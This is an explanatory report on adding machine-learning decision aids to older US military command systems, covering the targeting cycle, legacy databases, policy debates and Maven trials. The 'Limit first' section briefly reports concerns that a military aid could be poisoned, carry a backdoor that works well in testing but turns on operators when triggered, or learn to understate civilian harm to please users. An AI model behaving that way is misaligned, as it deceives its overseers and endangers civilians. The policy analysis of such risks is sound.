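# Adding Machine Learning to Older Military Command and Control Systems

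## How older command systems work and how AI is attached to them

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and systems through which a commander understands a situation, decides, and directs forces. Much of the equipment is old. US staffs keep their official records of foreign bases in a database with roots in the 1980s, plan air strikes on software from the late 1990s, and fill the gaps with spreadsheets, slides and telephone calls. Since about 2020 the United States, followed by NATO, has been attaching AI decision aids to these legacy systems, meaning command systems or databases still in use that were designed before the software now being added to them. An AI decision aid, which official papers call an AI decision support system (AI-DSS), is software that uses machine learning to sort information, flag objects or propose actions to a human who decides. Machine learning refers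 to methods that derive their rules from examples.

Officers, vendors and researchers disagree about how the aids affect speed and staff numbers. They also disagree about trust calibration, which is how well operators' reliance on an aid matches its reliability in the case at hand. Operators show automation bias when they accept a machine's output without enough checking or miss what the machine did not flag. Critics also fear that faster decisions will lead to escalation, an intended or unintended increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. The answers depend a good deal on which database holds the official entry, what happens to a record when it moves between systems, and when a person must approve it.

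Official definitions of command and control (C2) put the commander's authority first. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) quotes NATO's definition, which covers the authority, responsibilities and activities of commanders in directing forces and implementing orders. *AI in Military C2-Systems*, by van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues at NATO's centre of expertise on C2, treats command as the human side, including leadership and creativity, and control as the plans, rules, protocols and software. By this distinction, nearly everything in older C2 systems is part of control.

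### From a first report to a strike order

Most of these systems are used to take a target from a first report to an order to strike it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines a target as any entity or object that a force considers for engagement or other action. It may be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something that exists only on a computer network.

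Targeting begins with a satellite image, an intercepted signal or a message from a patrol. An analyst checks for an existing record of the place. If the object there seems important, staff open an electronic target folder and record what it is, what it does for the enemy, its exact location, what harm a strike might do to civilians, and what intelligence the force would lose by destroying it. Intelligence staff then vet the proposed target by checking that the information supporting it is accurate. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* names the CIA and the National Security Agency among the vetting bodies, and reports that a folder must already cover collateral damage and intelligence loss when it reaches them. Validation is a separate check that a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules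 of engagement.

Staff also compare the target with two lists. The no-strike list holds legally protected places, such as hospitals and churches. The restricted list holds places that need special approval, and a target's folder may include further limits, such as a ban on large bombs near a school. Military lawyers advise on all of this, but Air Force doctrine leaves the decision with commanders. Once the target is approved, specialists choose a weapon, a task the services call weaponeering, and planners assign a unit to deliver it. Aircraft receive their missions through a daily air tasking order, and artillery batteries receive fire orders.

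Doctrine separates deliberate targeting, where there is time to put the target into a plan, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets that turn up too late to be included. The distinction depends on the time available, not on whether the target moves.

### The legacy systems on that path

The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), run by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), holds what the US military knows about foreign facilities and forces. It is a system of record, meaning that its entry counts as official when sources disagree. A student guide from the Joint Targeting School (2017), which trains US targeting staff, describes MIDB as a group of databases that continuously copy their contents to one another across hundreds of nodes, several networks and different security levels. A facility's record includes a Basic Encyclopedia number that identifies the place, its category, its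 coordinates and an estimate of how accurate the coordinates are. MIDB also holds the target lists that the major US operational commands compile and maintain. An instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff covers how to manage those lists.

*Defense Intelligence* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, put MIDB's age at over 20 years, while Breaking Defense (2023) called it a 1980s-era database. They may differ because MIDB grew out of an earlier integrated database and took in data from several other systems. Analysts update its records largely by hand. Its planned replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), was running about a year behind schedule, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024).

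The central legacy system for air strikes is the Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS). Lockheed Martin developed it in the late 1990s to succeed an earlier planning system, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). TBMCS reached the air operations centre for the Middle East in 2000 and 2001. Planners use it to produce the air tasking order and its companion documents. It draws on two databases. One lists friendly units, bases, aircraft, weapon loads and airspace. The other, MIDB, supplies the target data, so a wrong facility record can enter air planning without anyone retyping it.

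Army and Marine Corps artillery uses the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), which was at version 6.8 in the 2017 guide. It receives targets, ranks them by the commander's priorities, pairs each with a gun, rocket launcher, aircraft or ship, and calculates how much ammunition the desired damage requires. A single priority table can hold 100 rules for pairing targets with weapons. AFATDS can run the whole sequence automatically or stop wherever the commander wants a human to intervene. Automation of this process is therefore much older than machine learning. Officers set the rules in AFATDS and can read them, whereas a machine-learning model learns its rules from data.

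Other applications connect to these three. The Joint Targeting Toolbox builds target lists from MIDB data and cannot run without it. The Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System lets the services agree on urgent targets and exchanges data with AFATDS, TBMCS and MIDB.

Much of the work happens outside all of these systems. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, staffs have built most of their recent prioritised target lists in Excel and PowerPoint. Over time the spreadsheet and the slides stop matching, as do the copies at different headquarters. If new information puts a building on the no-strike list, a planner with yesterday's spreadsheet may still send an aircraft to it. Combatant commands, the large headquarters that each run US operations in a region or a function, have a similar problem. Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse (2025), who serve in US European Command, write in *Modernizing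 Military Decision-Making* that these commands still rely heavily on paper reports, briefing slides, emails and phone calls for critical updates.

### Fixed messages, separate networks, slow programmes

Legacy systems exchange data mainly through fixed-format messages. The air tasking order, for example, follows a standard called United States Message Text Formatting. Such a format divides a message into named lines and each line into fields in a set order, often with a closed list of permitted values. The receiving computer can then read the third field of a given line as, for instance, an aircraft type, without interpreting prose. But if the format has no field for something, such as the confidence score that a machine-learning model attaches to its output, the sender has to leave it out, put it in a remarks line or wait for a change to the standard.

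Tactical data links apply the same principle to radio. On Link 16, the best-known NATO example, aircraft, ships and air-defence units share positions, radar tracks and orders as short binary messages of fixed types. Each unit transmits in time slots that planners assign in advance. Such links are fast and hard to jam, but they lack the capacity to carry an image archive or a paragraph of explanation.

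Classification also divides the data. The US military runs one network for unclassified traffic (NIPRNet), another for secret traffic (SIPRNet), and others for more sensitive intelligence and for work with allies. Data moves between these networks only under controls, either through approved gateways or by hand. This is one reason MIDB exists in so many copies, and why a shared drive often does not solve the spreadsheet problem. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that classification rules and poor communications often force staff to edit separate copies and reconcile them afterwards.

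Most of these systems are programmes of record, which have formal approval, agreed requirements and their own place in the budget, and which change slowly. Changing one also affects the systems connected to it. GAO found hundreds of intelligence, planning and operations systems connected to MIDB, and defence officials told the auditors that a number of them would need significant modernisation before they could connect to its successor. In the meantime, DIA has to keep the old database running alongside the new one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also cite as obstacles the procurement cycle, the interests of established contractors, and units that guard their data because they fear that outsiders will misread it or find errors in it. The Pentagon ordered common data standards in its Quadrennial Defense Review some twenty years ago. Since then, the sharing of sensor data and unit locations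 has improved considerably, but the sharing of data on ammunition stocks, truck availability and aircrew qualifications has barely improved.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

Air planning shows how these conditions affect timing. US doctrine allows 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day when aircrews carry it out. The stages below follow Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who take them from joint doctrine.

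| Stage | Hours before the flying day starts | Work | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's guidance into priorities for the air force | Air operations directive |
| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | Develop, nominate and rank targets | Joint integrated prioritised target list |
| Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | Choose weapons, match them to aircraft and crews, sequence the missions | Master air attack plan |
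| Order production and dissemination | 18 to 12 | Add call signs, radio frequencies, refuelling and airspace details | Air tasking order, special instructions, airspace control order |
| Execution | 0, lasting 24 hours | Fly the missions and adapt to events | Sorties |
| Assessment | During and after execution | Judge what the strikes achieved | Damage assessments and mission reports for later target lists |

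A new cycle starts every day, so several overlap. According to the Joint Targeting School, on any given day one order is being assessed, one is being carried out in the air, and one is being produced. Planners are choosing targets and weapons for a fourth and still discussing strategy for a fifth.

The cycle takes this long because each choice constrains the next. Planners match a target to a weapon, the weapon to an aircraft that can carry it past the air defences, and the aircraft to a crew. Then they add escorts, jamming aircraft, rescue cover and tankers, each of which needs fuel, a frequency and a slot in the airspace. Often they cannot give every target its best match, so they repeat the process. They cannot know three days ahead which aircraft will be fit to fly, so squadrons promise a set number of sorties with a general-purpose weapon load. If a target needs a different load, the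 operations centre and the unit have to call each other several times to arrange it.

The target list locks 36 hours before execution. Adding a target after that means pulling an aircraft off another mission, which disrupts the tankers, the escorts and the timing of other missions. Dynamic targeting can avoid this, but only a few aircraft wait on alert for it. One of the CSET study's two authors watched General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, repeatedly lose patience when he had to wait three or four days to hit a few dozen known targets that had just become urgent.

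The 72-hour timeline dates from the Vietnam War and still appeared in joint doctrine in 2018 and an Air Force manual in 2024. Some of that time goes to planning rather than clerical delay. The first 12 hours are spent deciding what the air force should try to do, and the order comes out 12 hours before the flying day so that crews can plan their missions in detail. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that AI could speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours. Those three stages last 24, 30 and 6 hours, but two of them overlap by 12 hours, so together they take 48 hours of elapsed time. Their argument is a forecast, since nobody has yet built the aid they describe.

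### What an AI decision aid does

The same study defines an AI decision aid by six functions, and holds that a system must perform all of them to count.

- Ingest: take in sensor reports, images, logistics data, orders and even chat messages, link what belongs together, and keep the result current.
- Generate: produce information for a particular user. An air defender gets a list of threatening aircraft and of units that could intercept them, and a supply planner gets a warning about batteries that will soon run short.
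- Enable: let users build their own displays, reports and workflows without waiting for a contractor.
- Automate: carry out the routine steps after a decision, such as writing and sending a correctly formatted order.
- Share: give other authorised users the same picture, with filters for classification and for what partners may see.
- Interface: exchange data directly with existing command and weapon systems, so that nobody has to retype it.

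Few of these functions need machine learning. It is used mainly in the generate function and also helps link data during ingestion. Interfacing, automating and much of sharing are conventional software engineering, which would save labour even if the aid contained no learned model. When a headquarters reports that its new system has made it faster, the connections between systems may have contributed more to the improvement than the model did.

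The main American example is the Maven Smart System (MSS), a data and targeting platform built by Palantir and used by commands across the US military. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with it in August 2020, and by early 2026 every combatant command held licences. NATO has its own version, NATO MSS.

### Four ways of attaching machine learning

Engineers can join machine learning to a legacy system in four ways, which differ in how much of the old system they touch.

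An overlay is an AI layer that reads from legacy systems, and sometimes writes to them, while leaving them in place. A read-only overlay copies their data, combines it and shows the result on a new screen. Quinn and colleagues state that European Command has drawn more than 150 live data sources into an environment that runs mainly on Maven. The command has kept its existing doctrine and digitized its manual procedures. A mistake in a read-only overlay can mislead a reader, but it cannot corrupt the official database or send an order. Staff must still type any decision into the old system, which causes delays and typing errors.

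An overlay with write-back can send data or orders into a legacy system, so nobody has to retype them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the Army's MSS doing this with AFATDS. MSS reads the status of artillery units and, once a human approves, sends them target assignments and fire orders. European Command's staff want to go further, with software that issues follow-on orders and adjusts supply plans after a commander has approved a course of action. Commanders want write-back because it is faster, but it also allows an error in the overlay to reach the system that directs the guns.

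Engineers can also embed a model in the old system, behind the screens that operators already know. The US military did this with rule-based programs in the 1980s, when it put expert systems, which apply hand-written rules, into its Patriot and Aegis air defences. AFATDS also has built-in pairing rules, which a learned model could replace. Embedding avoids the need to translate between two systems, but it ties the model to the old program's hardware, data and release schedule. Some systems cannot support a model. GAO reported that MIDB, for example, could not use machine learning at all.

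Replacement means retiring the old system and building a successor around modern data handling. MARS is to replace MIDB in this way. The Air Force is developing a cloud-based suite called KRADOS to replace TBMCS. Under Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the US Army intends to replace its older command systems with a shared data layer and applications that run on it. The old and new systems operate side by side during a changeover, so a force that chooses replacement still needs working connections between them for years.

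### One target record, step by step

The following invented example shows how an overlay with write-back works. The formats are simplified, and the order of events differs between commands. An opponent has begun storing rockets in a warehouse beside a railway. MIDB lists the building as civilian storage, in an entry last revised four years ago.

1. A drone photographs the site. An image classifier in the overlay converts the pixels into a box around an object, a label ("rocket resupply vehicle") and a score of 0.87.
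2. The overlay converts the position of the box in the picture into latitude and longitude, using the drone's location and camera angle, and attaches an error estimate of 15 metres.
3. The overlay has already read its copy of MIDB and converted each row into an object in its own data model. It finds the warehouse 20 metres from the vehicle and proposes a link. An analyst looks at the photograph and the old record, then approves both the label and the link.
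4. Staff open a target folder. A specialist with a certificate for the task measures the aim point again on precise imagery, because a satellite-guided weapon flies to whatever coordinates it receives. The new figures replace those from the drone and carry horizontal and vertical errors at 90 per cent confidence. Another specialist estimates the harm to people nearby.
5. Intelligence staff vet the target. They notice that the official entry still reads "civilian storage", and they ask the organisation responsible for the record to correct it, which an analyst there does by hand. Other staff check the no-strike and restricted lists, a lawyer gives advice, and the commander approves the warehouse as a target.
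6. The overlay reads from AFATDS which launchers are in range and what ammunition they hold, converts those status messages into its own model, and ranks the options. A fires officer picks one. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves the strike.
7. Write-back takes place. The overlay converts the approved object into a fire mission that AFATDS can accept. Latitude and longitude become a military grid reference, and the overlay's label becomes a code from the AFATDS list of target types. The photograph and the 0.87 have no field in the message, so they stay behind. If the overlay runs on a more highly classified network than AFATDS, the message also has to pass a release check.
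8. AFATDS runs its own tests on the mission, comparing it with fire-control boundaries, airspace in use and ammunition stocks. The operator sees the recommendation, accepts or changes it, and releases the order to the launcher.

People approve the record at several points, but they do not all see the same information. The analyst in step 3 saw a photograph, while the AFATDS operator in step 8 sees a grid reference and a code, and cannot tell from these that the case began with a score of 0.87 and a four-year-old entry. Each conversion can also lose or alter information. If staff had chosen an aircraft instead of a launcher, the record would have gone onto the prioritised target list and into TBMCS to wait for the air tasking cycle.

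### Classifiers, schedulers and language models

Three quite different kinds of software go by the name of AI in these systems, and they do not fail alike.

Image classifiers, like the one that labelled the vehicle, assign each input to one of a set of categories based on training examples. They make mistakes when new inputs do not resemble those examples. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention a model trained on winter or European scenes that has to find tanks in a desert, and another trained on sharp images that receives only blurred ones in combat. The confidence score is a poor warning of such errors because a classifier can give a wrong label a high score. A trained person can catch the error by checking the image, if they have the image and the time.

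Optimisation software searches for the best way to assign limited resources within set constraints. Allocating aircraft to targets is one such problem, and the CSET study compares it to the scheduling that parcel companies such as FedEx and UPS do every day. Much of this software involves no machine learning, though it is often part of an AI decision aid. It calculates reliably, but when it fails, it has typically solved the wrong problem because a constraint or fact was missing from the data. In one of the study's examples, a target needs four cruise missiles of a particular type, and the software finds two aircraft that can carry two each and two available pilots. If nobody has entered the pilots' qualifications, the plan looks complete even if neither pilot is qualified to fire that missile. Checking the plan is of little use here, so somebody has to check the inputs, in this case by phoning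 the squadron. The parcel comparison is also weakest here, because delivery companies do not operate under attack and have live data on every van and driver, for which the Air Force has no equivalent.

Large language models produce text by predicting likely continuations of their input. In air planning, they could draft the special instructions, which pilots read as ordinary prose, or prepare versions of an order that omit what a partner country may not see. They are prone to hallucination, the production of fluent statements that are false. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would confine the models to narrow jobs such as these, where they expect hallucination to be minimal, though they offer no test results for the claim. Even in these jobs, a model rewriting an order for an ally might drop an airspace restriction or leave in a secret detail, and the text would read just as smoothly. A reviewer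 can check a classifier's label against the picture, but can't detect a missing sentence from the draft alone and has to compare it with the original line by line.

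## Three views on how AI should enter command systems

People who write about these systems rarely defend the spreadsheets, slides and phone calls, but they disagree about what to do first. Some officials and researchers would add AI to the existing systems now and fix problems as they appear in use. Others would first rebuild the underlying data stores and networks, because AI added on top of them inherits their faults. A third group would restrict what AI may do in command until someone has shown that it is reliable, that a named person answers for its errors, and that its operators are trained to use it.

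### Attach now

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the bluntest case for speed in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, which commits the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Defense Department, to becoming an "AI-first" force. He describes military AI as a race and tells his staff that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend, though he may also have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, argued similarly at a conference that September. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) quotes him calling the way the department has always worked "the most risky course of action".

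Much of the memorandum concerns access to data. Every military department and component had 30 days to give Stanley's office, the CDAO, a catalogue of its data, its system interfaces and how to access them, at all classification levels. The CDAO may order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security rules. An office that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify itself to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can resolve the matter or take it to the deputy secretary. Previously, the person asking had to persuade the data's owner. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive any requirement not set by statute. A Pentagon memorandum of May 2021 had already called for the catalogues, so Hegseth mainly added deadlines and a way to overrule people.

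Hegseth also wants the department to learn by using the software. Operators are to get new tools early and report back within days, and the CDAO is to get them the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue for the same course in more detail. They examined ammunition resupply for Army artillery and the air tasking cycle, and concluded that the software was the easier part of both. MSS already holds the target list and could use it to forecast how many shells the guns will need. A resupply plan also requires information on the stock at each battery and depot, the available trucks and drivers, and the state of the roads. Individual units hold that information and often treat it as local administrative data. If planners cannot see it, a better model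 would not help them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would therefore break down the bureaucratic barriers first, while sending the aids to command centres during exercises and real operations so that staff gain experience and engineers learn what goes wrong.

Their best evidence that problems can be fixed while a system is in use comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps. Its first MSS experiment, in 2020, did not go especially well. Operators and software engineers kept working on the system together, and by 2022 it was central to the corps' targeting, with large reported savings in staff. However, this evidence covers only one corps, which had unusually committed leaders and worked mainly on artillery and missile strikes.

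Quinn and colleagues describe the same approach from inside European Command. One example is the decision support matrix, a table of if-then conditions that links enemy moves to the forces a commander would need in response. Staff officers used to fill it in by hand in PowerPoint. Quinn and colleagues point out that a single strike has a handful of preconditions, but committing a reserve force or launching an amphibious landing may have hundreds, which change while staff prepare the slides. Within ten months the command had a digital version connected to live data. The team, who run the programme, estimate that digitising this and other reports could save hundreds of staff hours a week.

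Hegseth proposes to judge success by usage, speed of deployment, cycle time and mission impact. Apart from a procurement benchmark for "model objectivity", the public text contains no measure of how often a tool misleads its users. Heavy use does not show that the output is correct, because a headquarters may use the tool on its commander's orders or for convenience.

### Rebuild first

The Army's case for rebuilding began with complaints from its own units. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, quotes General Randy George, then Army chief of staff, saying he was frustrated to see soldiers spend more time getting the network to work than fighting the enemy. The older command systems did their separate jobs well but did not work well together and were hard to use. George ordered the experiments that became NGC2.

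DefenseScoop's *Army’s next-gen command and control program will be a ‘clean slate’* reports that Joe Welch, then a senior civilian at Army Futures Command, told industry the design principle for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) was "clean sheet, unconstrained". Welch described a stack of layers. Soldiers see the applications at the top, which draw on a shared data layer. That layer runs on computers, which need radios, satellites or phone networks to carry the data between units. Welch said that if any one of these layers fails, NGC2 fails. An AI decision aid belongs near the top of the stack, so it can be no more current than the data that reaches it. Colonel Michael Kaloostian, also of Futures Command, said experiments had shown the Army would push far more data to front-line units than before, and warned that the network had to be designed for it.

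A shared data layer should also make software easier to change. In *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2* (Walker, 2026), Major General Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division tested the prototype, says the common data layer "is underwriting all of this". He expects his division to add and drop applications all the time, which is difficult when each one has its own database and hardware.

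Some of the reasons for rebuilding have little to do with AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Russian forces used radio signals to find and attack Ukrainian command posts, because traffic in older networks flows up to a large headquarters whose signals stand out. NGC2's contractors want every vehicle to look alike to an enemy listening in. An overlay on the old radios would leave the headquarters as visible as before. *Our Network Can't Be the First Obstacle in the Fight*, by Mingus (who was the Army's vice chief of staff), Marcelin and Daker, presents NGC2 as a way to turn the whole network "from a liability into a decisive advantage". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, extends the criticism to the other services in *Modern War Demands a Data-Centric, Cloud-Based Command and Control Architecture* (Real Clear Defense, 2026), saying that each runs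 its own tactical network with limited connections to the rest.

The main outside evidence comes from auditors at GAO. Since 2019 the Pentagon has pursued a concept now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), under which the services, the combatant commands and allies would share data across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. In January 2023 GAO found that the department had not yet worked out which existing systems would contribute. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), GAO's latest full audit of the joint effort, is based on interviews with all 11 combatant commands. It describes operations centres where analysts read data from several screens and type it into another system, a practice known as the "swivel chair". The Pentagon concedes in its strategy that its organisations cannot use AI effectively on the data flowing into these centres.

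By October 2024 the team in charge had defined 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, but it had no framework for guiding investment towards them or measuring progress. GAO lists eight combatant commands with large data-sharing projects, which they pursued largely in isolation, and officials at several commands could not explain how their work contributed to the joint goal. Contractors' proprietary interfaces made it hard to connect applications. After the CDAO used one contractor's AI software in its experiments, officials from several organisations worried about becoming dependent on a single vendor.

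Classification caused some of the longest delays. It is difficult to change a record's marking once it has been closed to foreigners, even if sharing the record would serve US interests. The United States may share data with both Australia and Japan, but it also cannot put them in the same data environment unless they have agreed to share with each other. The officials GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on the classification problem, and CJADC2's leaders said it was outside the scope of their work.

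GAO recommended a framework for guiding investment, a way to share lessons from experiments, and a proper assessment of the obstacles. The Pentagon partly accepted the framework recommendation and accepted the other two. In July 2026 GAO still listed all three as open.

These findings support the rebuild-first view of the problem better than they support its solution. GAO asked for common direction, not a full rebuild, and a new data layer would not change a classification rule or an agreement between Tokyo and Canberra. The audit also partly supports those who would attach AI now. In one experiment, the CDAO joined two existing systems so that planners could see immediately whether supplies would support a proposed operation, and some commands have since adopted the capability. CDAO officials also told the auditors that the department would never have a single data repository or integration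 layer, so a commander who waits for a finished foundation may wait a very long time.

Still, the argument about inherited defects is hard to dismiss, as the ammunition example shows. Artillery units report their stocks through logistics status reports, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Hegseth's orders might make all of those reports available within a month without correcting any of them. An overlay would then show the wrong shell count to more people, sooner, on a screen that looks authoritative. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope that an Army digital reporting project will improve the figures at the source, which is itself a repair to the underlying system.

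### Limit first

Those who want limits start from a gap in the rules. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), attribute this gap to an assumption that such software leaves human judgment intact because a person still approves the strike. They think the assumption is wrong because, by the time an officer sees a ranked list, the software has already selected what to include, ordered it and described the risks. Under time pressure, the officer has little chance of checking any of that independently.

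Rosen and Anderson-Samways list possible failures beyond the usual worry about mislabelled images. An enemy could corrupt a model's training data or feed it false sensor readings. Someone could tamper with a model so that it works well in testing but works against its operators when a particular trigger appears. A model might learn to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm, or to understate expected civilian harm because its users prefer low estimates. Researchers have observed these kinds of failure in experiments with advanced models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say such failures could plausibly occur in military aids, but do not document a case from operations.

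They make four recommendations.

- Extend Directive 3000.09 to decision aids. A specific person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated a target or recommended lethal force, and operators would carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. The Pentagon would keep logs and readable records of the model's reasoning, and lawyers would review the aids as a "means or method of warfare".
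- Pay for research on reliability and security, including more testing before the standard assessment framework that Congress has required is ready, and trials in simulated military settings with time pressure and a risk of escalation.
- Set purchasing standards for resistance to manipulation and for following commanders' intent. Suppliers might also have to provide faithful reasoning records and declare where they cannot interpret their own systems.
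- Train operators, commanders and technical staff in how the aids fail.

The demand for reasoning records suits language models, which can write out intermediate steps. It is less use for image classifiers and scheduling software.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) wrote *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* for commanders who already have an AI system. In the version CSET published, they ask whether the system has a clear purpose, whether its training data supports its conclusions, and how well people and software perform together. They separate predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate where a shell will land, but no amount of computing power will let it predict with certainty what an enemy general will do tomorrow, and there is little data on past wars to learn from. A commander who sees both kinds of prediction on the same screen may give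 them equal weight.

Probasco and her co-authors propose remedies that resemble the way armed forces already handle dangerous equipment. Commanders would decide when, where and for what purpose staff may use an aid. Operators involved in lethal operations would take an exam, units would go through regular certification, and a designated officer would record faults and misuse, much as the services record accidents. These requirements are difficult to combine with Hegseth's timetable. If new models arrive within 30 days of release and certification takes longer than the interval between models, a unit will usually be running an uncertified version. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must go, whereas Probasco and her co-authors make certification a condition of use.

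Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research organisation, is more sceptical of bringing AI into command systems. *The Autonomous Conductor?* warns of "cognitive compression", in which a commander remains formally in charge but chooses among options that machines have shaped. It cites press reports from Gaza that some human checks of AI-supported targeting decisions took as little as 20 seconds. It also asks whether armies need the faster tempo at all, quoting the researcher Zena Assaad on a "fabricated fear of falling behind". Neither Hegseth nor the Army's leaders address that question, since both assume that the faster side wins.

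The case for limits is weak in its comparison with existing practice. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall that NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and that a US aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. Large staffs and elaborate procedures did not prevent either strike. If a good aid would have caught some such errors, withholding it also leads to deaths, and neither the IAPS memo nor the Ploughshares article tries to estimate how many. Carefully reviewing every target at every stage would also take up some of the staff time that the aid saves.

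### Where the views overlap

Emelia Probasco co-wrote both the 2024 safety paper and the 2026 study that urges commands to deploy AI in real operations. The two are compatible, since the later study lists automation bias, weaker critical thinking and pressure to shorten complex judgements among the risks. It leaves open whether an aid should eventually replace TBMCS, the old air-planning system, and warns that a faster process rarely improves operations much unless decision roles and human oversight change with it.

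Others combine the views. Quinn and colleagues are enthusiastic about AI, but they describe their first task as building a digital foundation, and they consider training essential. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Army Secretary Dan Driscoll defends NGC2, a rebuilding programme, by saying that the greatest risk is moving too slowly, which is Hegseth's argument almost word for word. Hegseth addresses one of GAO's chief complaints by ordering programme managers to insist on open, modular interfaces that outsiders can connect to without the main contractor's help.

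The engineering also overlaps. Stanley says Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that staff used to analyse data, so an overlay can gradually become a replacement. NGC2 keeps some legacy systems and connects them to the new data layer.

Part of the disagreement arises because the writers have different tasks in mind. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write mainly about supply and scheduling, where a planner can often correct a bad suggestion before anyone is hurt. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write about the use of force, where a mistake may be irreversible. A reader could reasonably want an ammunition overlay next month, a new data layer within five years, and strict limits on target recommendations until test results are available.

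### Five disputed questions

Hegseth has said that usage and mission results will decide which AI projects keep their funding. For NGC2, GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) offers a test from successful companies, which may stop a project that cannot meet critical needs in time and within available resources. Supporters of the three views have otherwise said little about what would change their minds, so most of the tests below are inferences from their arguments.

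1. Are the gains real? The case for attaching AI now would suffer if fair comparisons, with the same task and the same standard of accuracy, showed little saving, or savings that came from skipping checks. Solid gains on top of unreformed data would count against rebuilding first. They would also oblige advocates of limits to reckon with the cost of delay.

2. Where does integration fail? If overlays mostly spread old errors faster than users correct them, attaching first is a mistake. If everyday use exposes bad records that had gone unnoticed for years, the argument for waiting until the foundations are sound loses much of its force. Advocates of limits on AI would have to think again if most serious errors came from stale databases and hurried staff, with the models playing little part.

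3. Is replacement safer? Long delays, rising costs or new security faults would count against rebuilding. GAO has already found that the Army lacks both a detailed schedule for its 2032 fielding goal and a cost estimate for the programme's whole life. Evidence against overlays would include connections that break whenever an old system changes, or dependence on one vendor that costs more to escape than a new system would have cost to build. If either approach proved reliable without the extra certification and purchasing standards, the case for those limits would be weaker.

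4. Do operators trust the aids to the right degree? Advocates of limits should relax some of them if trained operators, working at wartime speed, catch an aid's mistakes about as often as they catch a colleague's. Those who would fix problems in use have to worry if operators approve bad recommendations that they would have rejected unaided, and if experience does not cure the habit. Such a result would trouble the rebuilders too if it persisted when the underlying data was good.

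5. Do faster decisions make escalation more likely? Advocates of limits would lose an important argument if staffs with AI spent the time they saved on deliberation, and escalated no more often than staffs without it. If faster staffs instead acted sooner on ambiguous warnings, that would count against Hegseth's claim that speed wins. It would count equally against the Army's case for NGC2, because the Army promises faster decisions as well.

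## What US trials have measured

The best-known figure for how much staff time an AI decision aid can save comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 of its soldiers used the Maven Smart System (MSS) in 2022 to do targeting work that had required 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. They think savings on that scale are also possible in ammunition supply and air planning. If the figure is sound, it is a strong argument for adding AI to existing systems now, because few commanders would wait years for a new data layer if they could have a hundredfold saving sooner.

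### Twenty people for two thousand

The corps's first test, in August 2020, went badly enough to leave doubters, but Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the artillery side of the work, said it showed "the art of the possible". The corps then developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. General John Cogbill of the corps recalled that the series began as "just a fires exercise" (MeriTalk, 2024). The software took in surveillance of a broad area, picked out possible targets and passed them digitally to a unit that could shoot.

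The exercises then grew larger. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how each exercise started with basic simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Soldiers looked for potential targets, identified and located them, narrowed the list to those they could lawfully strike, ranked them and assigned them to firing units. Developers revised the software every 90 days, in time for the next exercise. In October 2021, other services and combatant commands connected their own software and equipment to MSS, so the trials involved real sensors, units and weapons.

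Probasco's team based its account on interviews with current and former members of the corps, Pentagon intelligence officials and contractors, none of whom it quotes by name. It also watched one development exercise in June 2023. Her original claim is more careful than the version that later circulated. She writes that the corps had shown it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps used about 20 people, while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". The passage includes no number of targets, time per target or error rate.

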